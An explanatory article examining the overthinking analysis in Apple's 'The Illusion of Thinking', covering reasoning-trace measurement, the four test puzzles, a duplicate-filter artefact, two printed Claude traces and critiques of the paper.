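# Overthinking in reasoning traces: the analysis in Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

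## Reasoning models and overthinking before June 2025

In research on language models, overthinking means continuing to reason after reaching a correct solution. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), reported it in a model solving puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then kept exploring wrong ones. Most of the paper concerns how accuracy falls as puzzles grow, and the overthinking result comes from one part, which examines the text the model writes before it answers. Other groups had already described overthinking in school mathematics, with their own definitions and measures, and the Apple researchers took the term from them.

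### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. An ordinary model starts answering a question almost immediately, but developers train reasoning models to write out long working before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace, and its length in tokens is the usual measure of how much reasoning the model did. Shojaee and colleagues call these systems "large reasoning models" or "thinking models", and call their traces "thoughts".

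Training for reasoning models relies largely on reinforcement learning that rewards traces ending in a correct answer. This reward does not by itself penalise unnecessary length. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, first showed how much the method could achieve, but OpenAI kept its traces hidden. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the traces of DeepSeek-R1 public in January 2025, and researchers could also read those of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most studies of overthinking from this period therefore use DeepSeek-R1 or another model with visible traces.

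A reasoning trace usually contains more than one attempt at the problem. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, examined 400 of R1's traces and found a regular pattern. The model restates the problem, works through it once at length to an interim answer, and then reconsiders, often several times, with openings such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". In one example, R1 is given a schoolbook problem in which a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, and it has to find the total. It reaches 3 on its first pass. It then checks whether "half that much" could refer to something else, gets 3 again, and returns to the same question before answering.

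Anyone who knows the answer is 3 can mark each of those attempts right or wrong and note how far into the trace it comes. For a puzzle whose solution is a list of moves, a program can do the marking. This checks what the model wrote, but doesn't show how closely the text follows the computation that produced the answer. Marjanović and colleagues use the word "thought" but warn that they do not assume any likeness to human thinking.

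### Where the term came from

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) used the term "overthinking" before reasoning models existed. Their paper, *Shallow-Deep Networks*, applied it to image classifiers, which pass a picture through a stack of layers and produce a label at the end. They attached small extra classifiers partway up the stack and found that the network could often have given the right label well before the last layer, so the remaining layers were wasted work for up to about 95% of images. In up to about half of the network's errors, an earlier layer had the right label and later layers changed it. They called these the wasteful and destructive effects of overthinking. The distinction is still useful because a reasoning model can also waste computation by repeating a right answer, or give a wrong answer after abandoning a right one.

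The use of "overthinking" for reasoning models goes back to December 2024, when Chen, Xu and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University defined it in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* as spending excessive computation on questions that are very simple or whose answer is already evident. When asked for 2 plus 3, the reasoning models they tested used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview from Alibaba's Qwen team, produced 13 solutions in a single response, including one that converted the numbers to binary and another that used Roman numerals.

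The researchers defined a solution as any part of a response that explicitly contains an answer, and used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to split each response into solutions. They tested QwQ on three sets of math problems: ASDIV (elementary school), GSM8K (grade school word problems) and MATH500 (high school competitions). They tested DeepSeek-R1-Preview only on MATH500, because they could access it only through a web page with a limit of 50 messages a day. Most responses contained two to four solutions. The first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases and generally took up less than 60% of the tokens.

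Chen and colleagues computed the 92% only over responses that contained a correct answer somewhere, so it excludes problems the model never solved. Their slides for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning give "more than 85%" instead. On either figure, later solutions seldom corrected a wrong first one, at least on problems of this difficulty.

Two measures of efficiency follow from the same counts. The first, outcome efficiency, asks what share of the text was needed to reach a right answer. Over m problems it is

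outcome efficiency = (1/m) × Σ σᵢ × (Fᵢ / Tᵢ)

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens in the response to problem i, Fᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer, and σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. In the 2 + 3 example the first solution ends after 39 tokens of 901, which gives 4.3%. The second measure allows for the possibility that solving a problem in several ways has some value of its own:

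process efficiency = (1/m) × Σ (Dᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here Dᵢ counts the tokens in solutions that take a new approach, whether or not they are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the solutions by approach. It put QwQ's 13 solutions into seven groups, and the first solutions from each group total 323 tokens, or 35.8% of the response.

On ASDIV, QwQ's outcome efficiency was 41.8%, compared with 95.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional model that gives only one solution. Llama's score equals its accuracy because Fᵢ and Tᵢ are the same for such a model. QwQ was slightly more accurate, at 96.2%, but used about 715 tokens per problem to Llama's 167. The waste was greatest on easy problems. On MATH500, QwQ averaged 3.75 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.0 on the two hardest, even though its responses to hard problems were longer.

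Outcome efficiency treats every token after the first correct answer as waste, but the model has no answer key, and a careful student would also make a second pass to confirm the first. Chen and colleagues trained QwQ to prefer shortened versions of its correct responses to its longest ones. When the shortened versions stopped at the first correct solution, tokens per problem on MATH500 fell from about 2,408 to 1,016, and accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. When they kept one further correct solution as a check, the model used about 1,331 tokens per problem and scored 92.8%. A two-point difference is only ten of the 500 problems, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the view that one check is useful and most further checking is not.

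In the published version, Chen and colleagues use the term "long reasoning models" and emphasize redundancy, with models generating repeated solutions that add little to accuracy or diversity. This is mainly Kaya's wasteful effect. The Thoughtology paper, which appeared in April 2025, examined whether long reasoning also does damage.

Marjanović and colleagues had R1 attempt each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, 50 times, and sorted the traces for each problem into five groups by length. For a number of problems, and for the set as a whole, accuracy rose with length and then fell. In multiplication, the same pattern appeared only for numbers of seven to eleven digits, where very long traces did considerably worse than moderate ones. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed beyond twelve, whatever the length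 of the trace. On GSM8K, R1 wrote 1,388 tokens on average when its output was not restricted, and the researchers could cut that nearly in half without much loss of accuracy.

Comparing traces of the same problem removes the most obvious confounder, problem difficulty, which can produce both long traces and wrong answers. It does not establish that the extra length caused the errors. Marjanović and colleagues offer two explanations, with an example of each. In the first, R1 starts with a wrong approach and keeps trying until it gives up, so the length is a symptom of failure. In the second, it finds the right answer, wrongly rejects it while checking, and ends on a different one. Only the second is overthinking in the sense of reasoning past a correct solution. Telling the two apart requires knowing where in the trace the right answer appeared, which a plot of accuracy against length does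 not show. Marjanović and colleagues also say that their results are not an argument against letting models reason longer on problems that short traces cannot solve.

### The Apple authors and their four puzzles

Parshin Shojaee, then an intern at Apple, and Iman Mirzadeh share first authorship of *The Illusion of Thinking*, which they wrote with Keivan Alizadeh, Maxwell Horton, Samy Bengio and Mehrdad Farajtabar. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Bengio, Farajtabar and colleagues (2024) had already questioned models' mathematical reasoning in *GSM-Symbolic*, which turned GSM8K problems into templates and found that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding one clause that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer cut performance by up to 65%.

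For the 2025 paper, the group used puzzles instead of mathematics benchmarks in most of its experiments, because models may have had the benchmark problems in their training data and nobody can make a competition problem harder in regular steps. A puzzle has a size, N, that the experimenter can raise by one. Its rules are simple enough for a program, the simulator, to play through any proposed list of moves and report the first illegal one. A solution is correct if every move is legal and the last one reaches the goal state, even if a shorter solution exists.

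Checker Jumping uses a single row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue ones on the right and an empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over exactly one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Checkers of the same colour cannot pass each other, so each of the 2N checkers travels exactly N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Every red checker must pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps. Each jump covers two squares in one move, so the number of moves is 2N(N + 1) − N^2, which equals (N + 1)^2 − 1. This gives 3 moves for one checker of each colour and 24 for four of each.

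In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river by boat. The boat holds two people when N is 2 or 3 and three people when N is larger, and it cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Two pairs need 5 crossings and three pairs need 11.

Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack, and must build one stack in which blocks from the two original stacks alternate. With four blocks, for example, A under B and C under D must become one stack ordered D, B, C, A from the bottom. The minimum number of moves grows roughly in proportion to N.

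The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs, numbered 0 to 2, and N disks, numbered by size from 1 for the smallest. The disks start on peg 0 with the largest at the bottom and must end on peg 2 in the same order. The solver moves one disk at a time from the top of a peg and may not put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to peg 2, the other N − 1 disks must all be on peg 1, and afterwards they must all move again to land on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. At N = 3, River Crossing takes 11 moves and Checker Jumping takes 15, so the same N can require a different number of moves in each puzzle.

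With two disks the formula gives three moves. The simulator reads each move as a triple of disk, starting peg and destination peg.

| Move | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2, 1 | empty | empty |
| [1, 0, 1] | 2 | 1 | empty |
| [2, 0, 2] | empty | 1 | 2 |
| [1, 1, 2] | empty | empty | 2, 1 |

Each row lists the disks from the bottom up. No shorter solution exists, because disk 2 has to move once and disk 1 has to move twice, out of the way and back on top. A solver who played [1, 0, 2] and then [2, 0, 2] would fail at the second move, which puts the larger disk on the smaller. A longer solution would still count as correct, for example one that takes four moves by moving disk 1 to peg 2 and then to peg 1 before continuing.

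Shojaee and colleagues print a trace in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet solves this puzzle. The model writes out the three moves in the table almost immediately and then, by the authors' count, goes through the same solution six more times without changing the moves. Some of the repetition has a reason, since at least two of those passes deal with the description of the goal, which the model interprets as garbled.

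## June 2025: where right and wrong solutions appeared in the traces

To measure how common overthinking is and how it changes as puzzles grow, Shojaee and colleagues had a program pick out the solutions in a large set of traces and mark each one right or wrong. All the traces came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on. The researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 in their accuracy experiments but did not report this analysis for it.

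### How the researchers located the solutions

The researchers collected 25 responses from Claude for each puzzle at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per response. They left the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, at its default of 1.0, so the responses differ. Each puzzle has one fixed starting position at each size, so the 25 traces are repeated attempts at the same problem. The researchers dropped responses that did not follow the requested format, a detail added in the conference version of the paper.

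The prompt for every puzzle requires the model to include the complete list of moves whenever it explores a potential solution in its thinking. The method depends on this requirement, because Claude might otherwise have described an attempt in prose or written out only half of it, leaving the program nothing to check. The requirement also makes the traces a little artificial, since the model may write out more full lists than it otherwise would.

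The program searched each trace for bracketed lists, mainly those introduced by "moves =". It removed comments, put the moves into a standard format and discarded lists that were not structured like a solution. It then divided the number of tokens before each list by the total number in the trace, so a list found 300 tokens into a trace of 3,000 has a position of 10%. The researchers counted tokens with cl100k_base, which they describe as the model's own tokenizer, though it is OpenAI's. This mistake should hardly matter, because each position is a ratio of two counts made with the same tokenizer.

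If the same list of moves appeared more than once in a trace, the program kept only the first. This duplicate filter, described in two sentences of the appendix, has a large effect on the results for easy puzzles.

Finally, the simulator checked each remaining list. Shojaee and colleagues do not explain how they treated fragments. If a model checking its work wrote the first three moves of a seven-move solution in brackets, and that list passed the format check, the simulator would mark it wrong for not reaching the goal. Some of the candidates marked wrong may therefore be parts of correct solutions.

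In the position chart, a wrong candidate at 60% is a complete list of moves that appears 60% of the way through the trace, whichever of its moves is illegal. Hongsup Shin (2025), reviewing the paper for the Austin ML Journal Club, describes the chart as showing when in the solution sequence the model makes its first errors, but the paper reports that separately.

### Three patterns and three accuracy regimes

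Shojaee and colleagues plotted the recorded candidates for all four puzzles by puzzle size and position in the trace. On easy puzzles, correct solutions tended to appear early and incorrect ones later. The researchers called this overthinking and said it wasted computation. On medium-difficulty puzzles, Claude mostly went through incorrect solutions before reaching a correct one. On hard puzzles, the traces contained no correct solutions. The researchers add that in failed cases the model often "fixates" on an early wrong answer and wastes the rest of its token budget.

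A second chart, which covers only the Tower of Hanoi, divides the traces into consecutive segments and shows the share of candidate solutions in each segment that are correct. In the version published in June 2025, this share fell over the course of the trace for puzzles with one to three disks (whose shortest solutions take 1 to 7 moves), rose slightly for four to seven disks (15 to 127 moves), and stayed near zero for eight or more (at least 255 moves). The body of the paper describes the small puzzles more cautiously than the caption does, with accuracy tending to "decrease or oscillate".

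The researchers had already sorted puzzle sizes into three regimes based on final answers, by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same underlying design. Ordinary models use far fewer tokens per answer, so in one comparison they gave these models more attempts for the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

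| Difficulty | Final answers | Candidates in Claude's traces | Tower of Hanoi sizes, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ordinary models do as well or better, with fewer tokens | Right ones early, wrong ones later | 1–3 disks |
| Medium | Reasoning models do better | Wrong ones early, right ones later | 4–7 disks |
| High | Both kinds fall to about zero | No right ones | 8 or more disks |

According to Shojaee and colleagues, the trace analysis "further validates" the three regimes. For hard puzzles, this agreement is almost automatic, because a model that had written out a correct solution would usually submit it. If its final answers are all wrong, its traces are unlikely to contain many correct solutions. The agreement on easy and medium puzzles is more informative, because where a solution appears in the trace is a separate question from whether thinking improves the final answer.

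The agreement is still loose, because the paper has no rule for where one regime ends and the next begins. Shin objects that the researchers seem to have drawn the boundaries after seeing how the models performed, with no statistical criterion, and that they do not explain why the four puzzles produce different distributions. A later version of the paper moves the four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle from the medium group to the easy one, which supports Shin's objection about the boundaries.

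### The effect of counting each solution once

The Tower of Hanoi has exactly one shortest solution for each number of disks. The solver has to move the smaller disks out of the way of the largest one, then move them back on top of it, and each of these steps is a smaller Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Those puzzles split the same way, down to a single disk, so a solver taking the shortest route never has a choice of moves.

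Once a trace contains the shortest solution, the duplicate filter makes the program ignore every later copy of it. Any candidate recorded afterward must be either wrong or correct but longer than necessary. Shojaee and colleagues do not discuss this effect. It and the filter's other effects described below are inferences from their published method.

To see how much difference the filter can make, suppose the model writes the right list early, checks it, tries something else that fails, and returns to the right one before answering.

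| Position | What the model writes | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Right list | Right | Right |
| 30% | Same right list | Not counted | Right |
| 60% | Wrong list | Wrong | Wrong |
| 90% | Same right list | Not counted | Right |

Accuracy falls from 100% in the first half of the trace to 0% in the second with the filter, but only to 50% without it. The last recorded candidate is wrong with the filter and right without it. The model generated an alternative and rejected it, but the filtered record makes it look as if the model found the right solution and then switched to a wrong one.

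The distortion can be larger when traces are pooled. Suppose 25 traces all contain the right list 10% of the way through. At 90%, the model repeats that list in 24 of them and writes a wrong list in the other. Without the filter, accuracy at that late point is 96%. The filter removes the 24 repeats and leaves only the wrong list, so accuracy drops to zero. This method would therefore produce a falling curve for almost any model that solves an easy Tower of Hanoi early and occasionally writes down something else afterwards.

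The filter is reasonable because a model that restates its answer ten times has explored only one solution, and counting every copy would let a few repetitive traces dominate the chart. The filtered chart shows whether new solutions are right at each stage of the trace. But if a puzzle has only one shortest solution, new solutions proposed after the first correct one have very little chance of being right.

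The effect varies among the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping no checker can move backward, so every complete solution has the same number of moves. With one or two checkers of each colour there are only two solutions, which are mirror images, so a trace can contribute at most two right candidates. River Crossing allows more correct solutions because the pairs are interchangeable. Swapping their labels turns one correct list into another, and the program would count both.

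The filter does not change the position of the first right list. In the invented trace, 90% of the tokens come after it on either way of counting, so outcome efficiency, the measure Chen and colleagues used for mathematics problems, would be 10%. The finding that Claude often solved easy puzzles early and kept going is therefore sound. The claim that it then kept exploring incorrect solutions is weaker, because the chart does not separate the remaining text spent on wrong solutions from the text spent rechecking the right one. In the two-disk trace, where Claude repeated the same three moves six more times, the program would record only one candidate, the right one.

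The finding for medium puzzles is less affected by this problem. The filter removes only repeats, so it cannot make the first right list appear later than it did. If that list appears 80% of the way through the trace, Claude had not written it out in full before then. Dropping later copies removes right candidates from the end of the trace, which weakens the reported pattern. But the filter strengthens the pattern when Claude repeats a wrong list late in the trace, because the program counts only the early appearance and so makes wrong candidates look earlier than they were.

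A lot of text can still follow a solution that appears late in a trace. Suppose an easy puzzle produces a trace of 1,000 tokens with the solution at 10%, and a medium one produces 20,000 tokens with the solution at 80%. The model writes 900 more tokens after solving the easy puzzle and 4,000 more after the medium one. These numbers are made up, but traces do get longer as puzzles go from easy to medium, and the charts show only proportions, so Claude may have wasted more tokens on the medium puzzles.

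### Solutions in the prompts

Each prompt includes an example to show the model how to write its moves, and for three of the four puzzles the example is a complete solution to one of the sizes in the test. The Tower of Hanoi prompt has all seven moves for three disks, with the same start and goal as the test puzzle. The River Crossing prompt has the five crossings for two pairs, and the Checker Jumping prompt has the three moves for one checker of each colour. The Blocks World example, which spreads three blocks over three stacks, has a different goal from the test puzzles.

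At those sizes, Claude could have produced an early right answer by copying it, so an early solution is weak evidence that the model solved the puzzle quickly. This is also an inference from the published prompts, and the position data can't be used to distinguish a copied list from one the model worked out. For the Tower of Hanoi, this problem affects one of the three sizes in the June version's easy group. The other two need only one move and three moves, so an early solution there is unsurprising.

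River Crossing is more of a problem because models mostly fail from three pairs upward, so the only easy size is the two-pair puzzle, and the prompt contains its solution. Claude did not always copy that solution, since it gets the two-pair puzzle wrong in a River Crossing trace that the researchers printed later. Even where Claude did copy, that would explain only why the right answer came early, not why the trace continued afterwards.

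### Large puzzles and final answers

A correct candidate for eight disks must contain at least 255 moves, and one illegal move, even near the end, makes the whole list wrong. If Claude works through 100 legal moves in prose and then stops, the program records nothing because there is no complete list to extract. Traces for large puzzles may therefore contain correct work even when they yield no correct candidates.

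Length also limits how many candidate solutions a trace can hold. If a move takes roughly ten tokens, a shortest solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and a 64,000-token response has room for around 25 of them. It has room for six at ten disks, one at twelve, and none at thirteen. Lack of space therefore doesn't explain the lack of right solutions at eight disks. At larger sizes, the model has fewer chances to succeed, so a lack of right solutions is weaker evidence that it can't solve the puzzle.

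Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, reran the Tower of Hanoi experiment and read what the model wrote. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would say that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, give the correct algorithm, and then output a wrong list without reasoning about it. Such a trace may contain no candidate solutions, and "fixating" on an early wrong solution would describe it poorly. Chan argues that the researchers should have looked at their data instead of relying on statistics or "running a regex", the kind of text-pattern search used to extract the lists.

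The duplicate filter makes fixation hard to identify even in traces that contain candidates. If Claude writes a wrong list early and repeats it until the end, the program records one wrong candidate near the beginning. It records the same thing if Claude drops that list and spends the rest of the trace on a different approach that it never completes. Only the first case is fixation, and someone would have to read the traces to tell them apart.

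The position charts also don't show whether the final answer was right. The invented trace contains a wrong list at 60%, but the model returns to the right one and would presumably submit it. Claude's actual results show a similar gap between candidates and answers. Its final accuracy with five disks was nearly perfect, but in the group that includes five disks, the accuracy of candidates improved only slightly over the trace.

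Kaya and colleagues distinguished wasteful overthinking from destructive overthinking. Shojaee and colleagues claim only the wasteful kind on the easy puzzles. They also found that ordinary models were sometimes more accurate than reasoning models on these puzzles, which would be expected if reasoning models occasionally reached a right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one. To show that this happened, they would have to count the traces that contain a correct solution but end in a wrong answer. They had the data, since their program extracted solutions from both the traces and the final responses, but they do not report the count.

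A model may also give a correct answer that does not appear in its trace. Chan found that models did much better on River Crossing with three pairs when the prompt used a familiar name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals". Chan reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later Claude Opus 4 sometimes seemed to answer correctly without reaching the answer in their traces, and suspects that they had memorised a solution from their training data. If so, the absence of a correct solution from a trace does not prove that the model could not produce one.

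## July to December 2025: the revised paper and its readers

Shojaee and colleagues revised *The Illusion of Thinking* in July 2025 and published it later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. They still say that Claude overthinks easy puzzles, but they describe the evidence more cautiously than in June. They also include two abridged traces from Claude, which show more clearly than the charts what the model was doing when it kept reasoning.

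### Changes to the trace analysis

In June, Shojaee and colleagues wrote that incorrect solutions to easy puzzles were "shifted more upward" than correct ones, which on their chart means later in the trace. In July they changed this to "comparable or shifted more upward", and they kept the new wording for the conference.

The change weakens the claim considerably. Where the two distributions are comparable, a wrong solution is about as likely to come before a correct one as after it, so the chart does not support the idea that Claude found the answer and then moved on to wrong ones. The researchers do not say which of the four puzzles this applies to. The duplicate filter should also have widened any gap between the distributions, since most of the repeats it removes on an easy puzzle are presumably late copies of correct solutions.

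The four-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle moved from the medium group to the easy one. The June caption listed it among the puzzles where accuracy improved slightly over the trace, and the July caption listed it among those where accuracy declined. The discussion of the chart does not explain the move. If the underlying data did not change, the puzzle's accuracy curve is probably close to flat.

The main text now adds that on hard puzzles, Claude often fixates on an early wrong solution and wastes its remaining tokens. The conference version also includes a new pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, in the accuracy comparison, but the trace analysis still covers only Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

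### The Tower of Hanoi trace

In one of the printed traces, for the two-disk Tower of Hanoi, Claude repeats the correct solution six times, going back for different reasons.

| Pass | What Claude does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Replays the moves and confirms that they reach the goal |
| 2 | Notices that the description of the goal looks incomplete, and assumes the standard goal |
| 3 | Rereads the task and replays the moves |
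| 4 | Returns to the description of the goal and considers whether disk 1 could be both top and bottom |
| 5 | Recalls a request for the minimum number of moves, and checks the notation |
| 6 | Remarks that it is overthinking, then derives the moves again from the standard algorithm |

The first pass is ordinary double-checking. Passes 2 and 4 respond to a line that Claude quotes as "Peg 2: [ (bottom) 1 (top)", which omits disk 2. Pass 5 responds to an instruction to "find the minimum sequence of moves". Neither quotation matches the Tower of Hanoi prompt in the paper's appendix, which lists every disk on the goal peg and asks only for "the sequence of moves". Either Claude misread its prompt or the researchers sent one that differed from the published template. If the researchers also used the faulty version for other small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, it caused some of the extra reasoning they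 attribute to the model.

The prompt does not explain every pass. Claude had calculated the three-move minimum for two disks before it wrote its first solution, so there was no open question for pass 5 to resolve. Passes 3 and 6 produced nothing new either.

This trace supports the researchers' claim under one of their descriptions of overthinking but not the other. In their review of earlier work, they describe overthinking as verbose, redundant output after the model has found the solution, and the trace is a good example of that. In their results, they say that Claude finds the right solution and then keeps exploring incorrect ones. The paper prints no example of this behaviour, and this trace contains no incorrect solution.

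### The River Crossing trace

The other trace is for River Crossing with two actors, a1 and a2, and their agents, A1 and A2. Claude correctly restates the rule that an actor may be with the other actor's agent only if their own agent is also present, then tries four opening moves and rejects them all.

It first sends both actors across, then rules out either one coming back alone, on the grounds that the returning actor would meet the other's agent without their own. But both agents are still on the left bank, so either actor can return safely.

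Next, Claude sends both agents across and brings A1 back, which leaves a2 with A1 while A2 is on the far side. This is a real violation, and bringing A2 back instead would cause the same problem for a1, so Claude is right to abandon this opening.

Claude then sends a1 and A1 across and brings A1 back. It objects that a2 is now with A1 and without A2, although A2 is still on the left bank. It makes the same mistake with the pairs reversed, when a2 and A2 cross and A2 returns.

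Three of the four rejections are therefore wrong, and each of those three openings leads to a legal solution in five crossings. The solution in the prompt begins with the last of these openings, so Claude ruled out the first two moves of a solution it had been given.

Claude then goes back to sending a1 and A1 across and returning A1. This time it accepts those moves and completes a plan.

| Crossing | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards | Legal? |
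|---|---|---|---|
| a1 and A1 cross | a2, A2 | a1, A1 | Yes |
| A1 returns | a2, A1, A2 | a1 | Yes |
| a2 and A2 cross | A1 | a1, a2, A2 | No, a1 is with A2 and without A1 |
| A2 returns | A1, A2 | a1, a2 | Yes |
| A1 and A2 cross | nobody | everyone | Yes |

Claude records everyone's position correctly after the third crossing but misses the violation. The researchers identify it, though their annotation puts a1 and A2 on the left bank when they are on the right. Swapping the third and fifth crossings would have made the plan legal. Instead, Claude writes that no actor was ever with the wrong agent and submits the plan as its answer.

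This is faulty checking, which Shojaee and colleagues label a failure of "constraint understanding and verification". The trace never contains a correct solution, so this is not overthinking in the sense of reasoning past one. Stopping the trace earlier would have prevented the wrong plan but would not have produced a correct one.

The trace also shows a problem with the position chart. Claude writes out only one complete list of crossings, near the end, and that list is wrong. The program would therefore record a late wrong candidate on an easy puzzle, and on the chart this looks the same as a wrong alternative that Claude explored after finding the right answer. The researchers do not mention excluding traces with wrong final answers. If they included them, some of the late wrong solutions on easy puzzles may come from attempts that never succeeded.

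Two traces can't show how common either behaviour is, particularly when the researchers picked them as illustrations.

### Waste and weak self-correction

The researchers mainly interpret overthinking as wasted computation, and press coverage repeated this interpretation. The Decoder's *Apple study finds "a fundamental scaling limitation" in reasoning models' thinking abilities*, from June 2025, describes models that sometimes found the right answer early but went on producing incorrect alternatives. "Sometimes" is a weaker claim than the paper's "often". In *Are 'Reasoning' Models Really Smarter Than Other LLMs?*, written for TechRepublic, Crouse (2025) likewise describes models spending tokens on incorrect ideas after finding the correct solution. The article's summary attributes this behaviour to DeepSeek-R1 as well as Claude, although the researchers analysed only Claude's traces.

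There is good evidence that Claude used more tokens than it needed on easy puzzles. The Tower of Hanoi trace is an example, and ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on such puzzles with far fewer tokens. It is less certain how Claude used the extra tokens. Both articles say it used them on incorrect alternatives, but in the printed trace it was rechecking.

Shojaee and colleagues also conclude more broadly that reasoning models have "limited self-correction capabilities". They toned down the rest of that sentence twice. In the June version, which Crouse quotes, these capabilities "reveal fundamental inefficiencies". This became "show significant inefficiencies" in July and "show clear inefficiencies" in the conference version.

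Easy puzzles are weak evidence for this conclusion. A model that already has the right answer has nothing to correct, and one that considers an alternative and then returns to its first answer has checked itself successfully. On medium puzzles, wrong solutions tend to come before right ones, as they would if the model were correcting itself successfully. The River Crossing trace is better evidence of a weakness, because Claude rejects legal moves and accepts an illegal one. Longer or shorter reasoning would not necessarily fix these errors in judging individual moves.

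### Criticism of the paper and the authors' reply

Most of the public argument was about whether the paper shows that reasoning models do not really reason. The programmer Simon Willison thought it received far more attention than it deserved, partly because its title appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of those models, asked in a headline whether the paper was "a knockout blow for LLMs". Sean Goedecke, in a post that Conffab republished as *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2026), doubted that puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi are a useful test of reasoning.

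The best-known written reply, Lawsen's (2025) *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, challenges the finding that accuracy collapses on large puzzles. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and makes three main objections. Models sometimes stop writing out a solution because it is too long, and their output gives this reason. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, yet Apple's researchers tested such puzzles and counted every response as a failure. And when Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves, they almost always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

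Lawsen does not mention overthinking or the trace analysis, but the point about River Crossing affects that analysis. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs, so the lack of correct solutions in Claude's traces at those sizes is not evidence about the model.

Another of Lawsen's arguments suggests a different explanation for overthinking. The Blocks World prompt asks for the minimum sequence of moves, but the simulator accepts any sequence that works. Lawsen points out that a model following the prompt would look for the shortest solution, not knowing that a longer one would pass, and argues that this makes the task harder than it looks. The prompt would also give a model a good reason to keep searching after it has found a valid solution. Any failed attempt at a shorter one would appear on the position chart as a wrong candidate after a right one, which is the pattern the researchers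 call overthinking.

The Checker Jumping prompt contains the same request. Every complete solution to that puzzle has the same length, so searching for a shorter one is futile, but a model has to work that out first. The published prompts for River Crossing and the Tower of Hanoi contain no request for the shortest solution, although Claude cites one in its Tower of Hanoi trace. The prompts may therefore explain some of the continued reasoning on two of the puzzles, and perhaps on the Tower of Hanoi. Running the same puzzles with a request for any valid solution would show how much they explain.

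Training could produce the same habit without any such request, because rewarding only correct answers does little to discourage a model from continuing past the first right solution, and an extra check occasionally catches a mistake. On this view, the repeated passes are a precaution that the model applies even to easy problems.

However, those passes may not affect the answer at all. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, who tested open reasoning models on mathematics questions and found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in the traces had "minimal causal impact" on the answers. Text that reads like careful checking may not reflect any actual checking, and the Tower of Hanoi trace does not show whether any of Claude's six passes involved it.

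Three Pfizer researchers, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), also criticised the collapse result in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They argue that the models fail because they have to carry out long solutions by hand, without tools. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes declared such solvable puzzles "logically impossible". When it could write and run code, o4-mini solved the puzzle for 20 pairs with a four-person boat. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had tools but failed at that size because it did not check its own flawed plan.

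Khan and colleagues list overthinking among the paper's findings, in much the same words as the original, and do not dispute it. Two of their criticisms of the collapse result also apply to the trace charts. One is that the researchers report averages without confidence intervals, which makes it hard to tell real differences from chance. This problem is most serious for the medium puzzles, where the reported improvement over the trace is slight.

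Small errors also add up over many moves. If a model gets each move right 99.99% of the time, it has only about a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks correctly. The same arithmetic applies to solutions inside a trace. At 99% accuracy per move, a list of 15 moves for four disks is correct about 86% of the time, but a list of 255 moves for eight disks only about 8%. A model could therefore use the right method throughout and still write very few correct candidate solutions for large puzzles.

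The July revision includes an appendix in which Shojaee and colleagues answer five criticisms, none of them about the trace analysis. They also report a new experiment on whether randomness in choosing tokens causes the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes that randomness, and it still collapsed. With eight disks it failed completely, whereas with randomness it had succeeded in 18.2% of attempts. This is useful evidence about accuracy, but they did not repeat the trace analysis at temperature zero.

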